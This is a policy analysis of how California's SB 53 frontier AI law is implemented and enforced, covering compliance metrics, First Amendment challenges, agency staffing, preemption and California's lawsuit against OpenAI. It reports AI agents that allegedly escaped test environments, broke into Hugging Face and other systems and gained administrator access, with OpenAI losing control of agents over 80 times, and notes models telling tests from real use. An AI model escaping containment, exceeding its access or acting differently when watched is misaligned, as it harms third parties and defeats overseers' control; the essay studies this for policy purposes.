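If safety frameworks halved the chance of a catastrophe from 2% a year to 1%, the chance of a decade without one would rise from about 82% to 90%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the law had worked, despite the large reduction in risk. Even if the true risk without frameworks were known and nothing else changed, researchers would need about 1,000 years of records for a good chance of detecting the difference.

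This problem can arise even with much more common harms, such as illness from restaurant food. In an earlier version of their paper, Ho and colleagues pointed out that a few outbreaks cause most hospital admissions for food-borne illness. Researchers who run short studies can mistake the end of an outbreak for the effect of a policy, while those who use more careful methods may miss a substantial effect. A single AI disaster would distort figures on AI harms far more than an outbreak distorts those on food-borne illness.

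A study of SB 53 would also lack a good comparison group, because the law covers nearly all the leading American developers and they release the same models in every state. Bennear could compare 14 states with the rest, and Christensen and colleagues could use thousands of mines outside the rule as a comparison.

Meat inspectors, who faced a smaller version of this problem, found it useful to measure salmonella on the meat, which is a step between a plant's plan and a person falling ill. AI researchers need similar measures of what happens between a developer's plan and any harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which SB 53 was meant to put into law, recommended policies that generate such evidence, including outside evaluations and reports of harmful events.

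| Possible measure | What an improvement would suggest | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of promised tests that staff finish before release | The developer follows its plan | The tests may be easy or irrelevant |
| Releases that the developer delays or changes because of a test | Results affect decisions | A safer set of models would also cause fewer delays |
| Hours that outside experts need to get past a model's safeguards | Misuse has become harder | The experts may miss methods that criminals find |
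| Escapes from test environments, per million hours of model use | Developers control their models better | Companies may detect or report fewer of them |
| Time from a dangerous event to its discovery and containment | Monitoring works | Nobody can time an event that stays undiscovered |

The outside experts' hours are the closest equivalent to salmonella on meat, because they measure the danger more directly than the paperwork does. They would be most useful if a team that the developer hadn't chosen repeated the exercise on each new model, with methods the developer hadn't seen. Even then, the measure would be weaker than a laboratory test, because models, unlike bacteria, may behave differently when they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

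Researchers would also have to check that a measure predicts harm. Christensen and colleagues could do this for mines, where injuries fell along with citations. With AI, near misses such as escapes might provide a partial check. If developers that finish more of their promised tests have fewer escapes, and detect them at least as well as other developers do, the tests are probably doing some good.

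Comparing each developer's work on different risks could help isolate SB 53's effect. The law covers risks such as biological weapons and loss of control but not bias or privacy. If a developer's testing for the covered risks improved after January 2026 while its work on the others did not change, the law would be a plausible cause. Growing commercial demand for cyber safeguards could produce a similar pattern, so the strongest evidence would be improvements in precautions that customers don't ask for, such as controls on models the developer uses only internally.

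## Agencies, courts and political support after a law is passed

SB 53 could lose much of its force even if no one amends it. A court could strike down a clause, Congress could preempt state law, or a governor could understaff the agencies that enforce the act. Sabatier and Mazmanian thought that social and economic change and the strength of a law's supporters probably mattered most over long periods. In Edelman's account, politics matters less because company lawyers and safety staff go on interpreting the law whoever is in office. Scholars who emphasize motives would expect politics to matter only if it changes what companies fear or value.

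### Which reforms last

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik followed several American reforms for years after Congress passed them. He chose reforms meant to benefit the general public at the expense of organised interests. The public usually stops paying attention once such a law passes, while the groups that lost have a strong reason to keep lobbying.

The airline deregulation of 1978 lasted. Congress later closed the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had controlled fares and routes, so an airline that wanted its old protection back had no agency to ask. Airlines also reorganised their networks around the new rules, so returning to the old ones would have been expensive.

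The Tax Reform Act of 1986 lasted less well. It removed many tax breaks in exchange for lower rates, but Congress kept the power to grant new breaks and soon began using it. A 1996 law was meant to phase out farm subsidies, but Congress voted emergency payments when crop prices fell, and in 2002 it brought back subsidies linked to prices.

Patashnik concluded that a reform is more likely to last if it breaks up the arrangements that supported the old policy and if people make investments that depend on the new one. His cases are few, and most concern markets or public spending. One reform he counted as a success was a national market for permits to emit sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain. Power companies had invested heavily in the market, but it collapsed after his book came out, following a 2008 court ruling and then new regulations.

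SB 53 does poorly on both of Patashnik's conditions. It didn't abolish any agency, and it requires documents that most large developers were already writing, so few people would lose money if California repealed it. The Illinois and New York laws may build stronger support because they will give some organizations a financial reason to defend them. Audit firms will earn fees from Illinois's requirement once it takes effect in 2028, and New York's office will receive income from the developers it oversees.

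### Disclosure laws in court

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. Since the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Zauderer*, courts have been lenient with rules that require sellers to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what they sell. Courts scrutinize other compelled statements more closely, and companies have used this to cut back two disclosure laws.

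The first was the SEC's 2012 conflict minerals rule. The Dodd-Frank Act required companies that use tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold to investigate whether their purchases were financing armed groups in or around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The rule required some companies to state that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'".

In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC*, a federal appeals court held in 2014 that this statement violated the First Amendment because it made a company "confess blood on its hands". The court reached the same result in 2015, by two votes to one. The duties to investigate and file a report remained in force, but in 2017 SEC staff announced they wouldn't recommend enforcement against companies that left out the more demanding parts.

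Most companies kept filing anyway. GAO counted about 1,300 filers in 2014 and about 1,100 in 2018, and mergers may explain some of that roughly 15% drop. This suggests that companies can keep making routine disclosures after much of the pressure to do so has gone, at least for a few years. The number of filers doesn't show whether companies investigated their suppliers as carefully as before.

The second law, California's AB 587, passed in 2022 and required large social media companies to send the Attorney General two reports a year that covered, among other things, whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. X Corp., which owns the social network X, sued. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court for the western states held that these provisions probably violated the First Amendment. California had defended them as transparency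 measures, but the judges thought a company's definition of hate speech was an opinion on a controversial subject. California agreed in a 2025 settlement not to enforce them.

The same court would hear an appeal over SB 53. A developer could argue that the act makes it take a position on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe and what counts as a dangerous capability, both of which are disputed. Safety frameworks are also longer and contain more argument than an ordinary product label. California could answer that developers only have to describe their own procedures for their own products, and that they remain free to explain why they think the danger is small. This answer seems stronger than California's defense of AB 587, but the developer would still have a real chance of winning.

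If a developer did win in court, it would probably be against the requirement to publish frameworks, because courts are generally more tolerant of requirements to report confidentially to a regulator. California might then keep the incident reports that outsiders can't see but lose the published frameworks that journalists and watchdog groups rely on.

xAI has already tried similar arguments against AB 2013, California's law on training data. It claims that the law forces it to speak and takes its trade secrets without compensation. Sokhansanj, in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, expects companies to raise such arguments against later transparency laws. The trade-secret claim would be harder to make against SB 53, because developers can redact secrets from what they publish.

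### The agencies and their capacity

Four bodies do most of the work of implementing the frontier AI laws that apply to the largest developers now or will apply from January 2027.

| Body | Staff | Main powers | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Office of Emergency Services | Governor proposed two positions for this work | Receives incident reports and risk summaries; can't inspect or fine | Reporting portal; evidence to legislators in August |
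| California Attorney General | Governor proposed eight positions for this work | Can investigate and sue, under SB 53 or other laws | Investigation of OpenAI, then a suit in November |
| New York's office in the Department of Financial Services | Developers pay for it; the act sets no number | Can write rules and collect disclosure statements | Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| European AI Office | More than 125 in 2025, across all its work | Can demand information and model access; the Commission can fine or order a recall | Enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |

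The Office of Emergency Services runs its portal through the state's cybersecurity centre. Developers and members of the public can use it to report critical safety incidents confidentially, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, and large developers can use it to submit their summaries of risk from internal use. The portal meets the act's basic requirement, but the office depends on what developers and the public submit because SB 53 gives it no power to inspect companies.

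Ten positions across the two Californian agencies would provide more than one official for each of the five to eight companies with the heavier duties. That may still be too few if a single investigation occupies the Attorney General's whole team. OpenAI alone can afford far more lawyers than the state proposed to hire.

New York's office could become the strongest American regulator of AI developers because it can add reporting requirements by rule. Top-down scholars of implementation would expect this power to help, since officials could correct a bad definition without waiting for legislators. However, the office will sit inside a department that has historically supervised banks and insurers. Its first leaders will decide whether it becomes a technical regulator or mostly keeps a register of companies and their owners.

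The AI Office has more staff and much stronger powers than either state, though many of its employees work on research, industrial policy and other parts of the AI Act. Because the Commission plans to start with private dialogues, outsiders will probably see little enforcement in the first months and will find it hard to tell whether the dialogues are productive or nothing is happening. A developer might, for example, correct its framework after a warning that is never made public.

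### What legislators know about compliance

Seven months after SB 53 took effect, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator best placed to oversee it, told officials that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She was speaking at the Assembly's 10 August 2026 hearing on the Hugging Face break-in, Mission Local reports.

She was not accusing any particular company. All the best-known developers had published frameworks by then, so her doubt was probably about substantive compliance or confidential reports. She also said it was "no secret" that when the legislature passed the act, no frontier company had yet had an incident that met its reporting thresholds.

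Confidentiality only partly explains why the Office of Emergency Services didn't give the committee a fuller account. The public can't obtain incident reports, but SB 53 lets the office share them with the legislature, so if it had received any, it could have told the committee more, perhaps in private.

Tara Gallegos, a spokesperson for Newsom, defended SB 53, telling Mission Local that the governor and Wiener had designed it "to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The act is designed that way, but legislators need to know what is going wrong to update it.

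Three yearly reports required by SB 53 should help from 1 January 2027. They are the incident summary, the Department of Technology's recommendations on definitions, and the Attorney General's anonymized summary of whistleblower reports.

None of these reports has to cover whether developers followed their own frameworks. If the first incident summary is empty, Bauer-Kahan could still fairly repeat her remark. The whistleblower report may be more useful for checking compliance, because an employee can disclose a broken promise that caused no harm, but its combined figures may not show which promise was broken or by which company. Legislators may have to wait for Illinois's audits or ask California's officials for a compliance review that SB 53 doesn't require.

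### California's suit against OpenAI

The Attorney General has better tools for finding out what happened. By early September, Bonta had announced an investigation into the break-in. At the end of that month he served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information, while continuing to monitor the wider industry's compliance with California law, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

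A subpoena could reach matters that outside researchers had not examined. METR and Redwood Research, the two groups that studied the incident with OpenAI's permission, looked at 18 days of activity. At OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards worked or how it handled the incident. OpenAI had detected irregular activity as early as May.

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack that involved hundreds of AI agents and lasted about two and a half days. The state alleges that OpenAI removed protections from models it knew were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment and missed signs that they had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI has acknowledged that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days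 later.

The state also alleges that the break-in was part of a pattern. It cites attacks on code databases, websites and foreign government health records, and one in which agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though International Business Times UK points out that this doesn't mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

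Bonta accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri objected that the state was singling out one company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified, and said that OpenAI had shared information and would continue to do so, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

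#### Two older laws

The complaint's caption cites two laws. One is California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is the civil code's provision on public nuisance, a centuries-old legal concept that covers conduct harming a whole community, such as polluting a river. Neither the caption nor the complaint's opening paragraphs mention SB 53.

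The act could still have an indirect role. Under the "unlawful" part of the Unfair Competition Law, the state can rely on a company's violation of another statute, which might be SB 53. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies, which would fit such a claim. But the caption does not support calling this the first SB 53 enforcement case.

Several features of the older laws probably attracted the state:

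| | SB 53 | Unfair competition and public nuisance |
|---|---|---|
| What the state must show | A breach of a listed duty, such as missing a report or departing from the framework | An unlawful, unfair or misleading practice, or a serious interference with the public's rights |
| Misleading statements | Covers statements about catastrophic risk or the framework; exempts reasonable statements made in good faith | Covers business statements generally; the state needn't prove an intent to deceive |
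| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $2,500 per violation for each defendant |
| Court orders | Only in the whistleblower provisions | Can change business practices and remove profits |

SB 53 did not clearly require OpenAI to report the break-in, since nobody was hurt. The state could have claimed instead that OpenAI violated its safety framework, but it would have had to prove that the company departed from a document full of phrases such as "as appropriate". Arguing that a company misled people is easier when it promised secure testing and constant oversight but its models were operating freely on the internet.

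The maximum penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the maximum would be $400,000, less than half of what SB 53 allows for one violation. But California courts have sometimes counted each misleading communication as a violation. The state won about $302 million from Johnson & Johnson in an earlier consumer protection case over pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. If a court found that OpenAI had misled 100,000 Californians and counted each as a violation, the maximum would be $250 million for each defendant.

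Any court orders may matter more than the penalties. Lecher (2026) reports in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* that the state wants OpenAI to change how it does business. If Bonta wins, a judge could order specific safeguards for testing, even though California's legislators had chosen to leave the choice of safeguards to developers.

#### What the choice of law suggests

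Florida's experience weakens the inference that SB 53 was the wrong tool for this incident. Florida has no frontier AI law, and when it sued OpenAI earlier in 2026 over harms linked to ChatGPT, it also used its deceptive-practices law and public nuisance, among other claims, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. State lawyers know these laws well and have decades of precedents for them, so Bonta's staff might have preferred them even if SB 53 had fitted the facts better.

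SB 53 doesn't seem to have helped California act sooner either. Alabama has no such law, yet the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI on 24 August, more than a month before California's.

Even so, the case could affect compliance with published frameworks. Under consumer protection law, if a company publicly promises a safeguard and doesn't provide it, the state can call the promise misleading whether it appeared in the company's SB 53 framework or in its voluntary safety policy. Anthropic and OpenAI have made many of their more demanding promises in their voluntary policies. Companies might respond by keeping more of their promises or making fewer.

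The Attorney General also treated two allegations from the same year very differently. In February, his office wouldn't tell Nolan whether it was investigating the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. After the July break-in, he investigated publicly and sued within four months. The February complaint was much closer to what SB 53 penalizes, but the break-in had an outside victim and received worldwide publicity.

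This supports the view that events and public attention influence enforcement more than the statute does. The comparison is imperfect because an intrusion is also more serious than a dispute about one row of a table, and a sensible prosecutor would prioritize it in any political climate. The office may also have looked into the February complaint without announcing it.

California had further influence over OpenAI because the company began as a charity and needed the Attorney General's acceptance when it restructured in 2025. Attorney General Rob Bonta obtained commitments that OpenAI would prioritize safety and stay in California, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). He has no comparable influence over Google or Meta, so developers with identical frameworks can face quite different pressure from him.

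### The threat of preemption

Federal law can override state AI laws in two main ways. Congress can pass a statute that displaces them (preemption), or a court can find that they already conflict with federal law or the Constitution.

In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many state AI laws. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. On 11 December 2025, three weeks before SB 53 took effect, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could also lose some federal broadband money under the order.

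An executive order can't repeal a state law, so companies still had to comply with SB 53. The order could still have discouraged enforcement, because California officials might have expected a federal lawsuit if they enforced the law. Wiener called the administration's position "absurd" and "outrageous" because it opposed state rules while offering no federal ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). He suggested SB 53 as a model for a national standard.

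The first big court fight has been over a different kind of law, Colorado's AI Act, which is mainly about discrimination in important decisions such as hiring and lending. xAI sued to block the act on 9 April 2026, as Simpson notes in *xAI v. Bonta*, and Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026) says the US Justice Department is also challenging it. A ruling against the act might not affect a law about catastrophic risk, but other states would learn from it how far the federal government is prepared to go.

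Congress was still deadlocked on preemption in August, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, expected a chance for a national law in early 2027, when a new Congress meets. He wanted mandatory safety standards and a mechanism to pause development.

The effect on compliance would depend on what replaced the state laws. If Congress copied the duties in California's SB 53 and gave a federal agency the money and technical staff to enforce them, substantive compliance might improve. If Congress displaced the state laws without replacing them, only developers' own promises, the market and European rules would restrain American developers.

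General consumer laws might survive either way. The 2025 moratorium had exceptions for some laws that apply to every industry, and a later bill could include similar ones. Bonta's suit relies on such laws, so his choice may have been politically safer as well as legally convenient.

### How support has moved since the break-in

OpenAI's position has changed the most. It opposed SB 1047 in 2024. Accounts of its stance on SB 53 in 2025 conflict, but The Next Web reports that OpenAI supported the act only after Newsom signed it. OpenAI then backed the stricter versions in New York and Illinois, and in August 2026 it became the first major lab to ask for changes to California's act.

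OpenAI describes its strategy as "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules that eventually become a national standard. Encode's Nathan Calvin replied that this "seems kinda like normal federalism to me". He found OpenAI's claim to have supported SB 53 "a little funny", but welcomed the request because legislators still tend to overlook the danger from unreleased models.

OpenAI risked little by making the request, because it came in the last days of California's legislative session, when an amendment had hardly any chance of passing. OpenAI didn't say whether it would monitor its models during training if the legislature failed to act. A company that supports a national standard may also want to get rid of state laws. Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, pointed out that some companies now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state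 AI laws less than a year earlier.

Support for regulating frontier AI has also grown outside the companies. In a letter announced by the Iowa Attorney General's Office, a group of state attorneys general demanded transparency from OpenAI about the break-in and argued that the company's failure to control its products put their states at imminent risk of substantial harm. Iowa's and Alabama's attorneys general are both Republicans, so the administration can't count on its own party in the states to leave AI companies alone.

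More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for a slowdown. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI have helped fund Wiener's campaign for Congress with hundreds of thousands of dollars. Patashnik expected a reform's survival to depend on groups with a reason to defend it. In this case, some of the people with a reason to defend the law work for the companies it regulates. They are also the people most likely to notice if their employer skips a promised test.

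People who agree that AI is dangerous don't necessarily support SB 53. In September Wiener and the legislators behind the New York and Illinois laws, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, asked the companies to negotiate a pact on the pace of development, with outside verification. According to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), they expected AI to advance faster than governments could currently act, but didn't see the pact as a replacement for legislation. By asking for it, they acknowledged that the laws they had passed had limits.

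Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two members of Congress who had urged Newsom to reject SB 1047, told Mission Local that they didn't regret doing so. Khanna wants a federal AI safety institute with regulatory powers, so he and Wiener disagree mainly about who should regulate AI.

California's finances, however, give its governor a reason not to antagonize AI companies. AI investment, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, helped turn the state's multi-billion-dollar deficit into a surplus, according to budget projections cited by the Los Angeles Times. A governor who drove either company away would soon have less to spend. Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI despite this, but he is elected separately from the governor and doesn't have to balance the budget.

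Newsom leaves office in January 2027, the same month the first reports are due. His successor will propose the next budget and can choose new leadership for the Office of Emergency Services. Wiener said in February that mandatory audits, which he had dropped from SB 53, could return under the next governor. He would be the natural candidate for the role that Sabatier and Mazmanian called the "fixer", but he spent 2026 running for Congress.

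The record since January is good evidence for one of the top-down school's claims, because official effort increased sharply after July while the text of SB 53 stayed the same. There is much less evidence that the added effort made developers follow their frameworks more closely. OpenAI tightened its safeguards after the break-in, but it might have done so because the incident frightened its managers or damaged its reputation, regardless of what the Attorney General did.

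### What would settle the question

Political attention and the companies' own alarm both rose after the same event, so their effects are hard to separate. Researchers need cases in which only one of them changes.

Press and official attention may fade before incidents become less frequent. Suppose that by late 2027 the press has lost interest and the Attorney General has moved on to other work, but models still escape from their test environments as often as before. If developers then let expensive precautions lapse, outside pressure was probably sustaining them. If developers keep the precautions, they have more likely learned from the incidents or made the precautions routine. Auditors with access to test logs could check whether the precautions are still in use.

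Staffing offers another test, because a new governor could fill the ten proposed positions or leave them empty without amending the act. The most informative cases would be breaches that never made the news, such as a skipped test that an employee reported privately. If a fully staffed office investigated these breaches and developers began completing more of their promised tests, much of the improvement could be attributed to money and official commitment. Edelman's account would be more plausible if staff numbers rose but officials kept accepting the companies' readings of vague promises.

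Federal preemption of the state laws would be the most severe test of why developers comply. Most of the companies would still answer to the European Commission, so researchers should look at duties that only the American laws impose, such as publishing the full framework and justifying material changes to it. Developers that still did both several years after Congress had displaced the state laws would have some motive other than American law. If they cut back to what Europe requires as soon as they legally could, their earlier compliance had depended mostly on the state laws and the political support for them.
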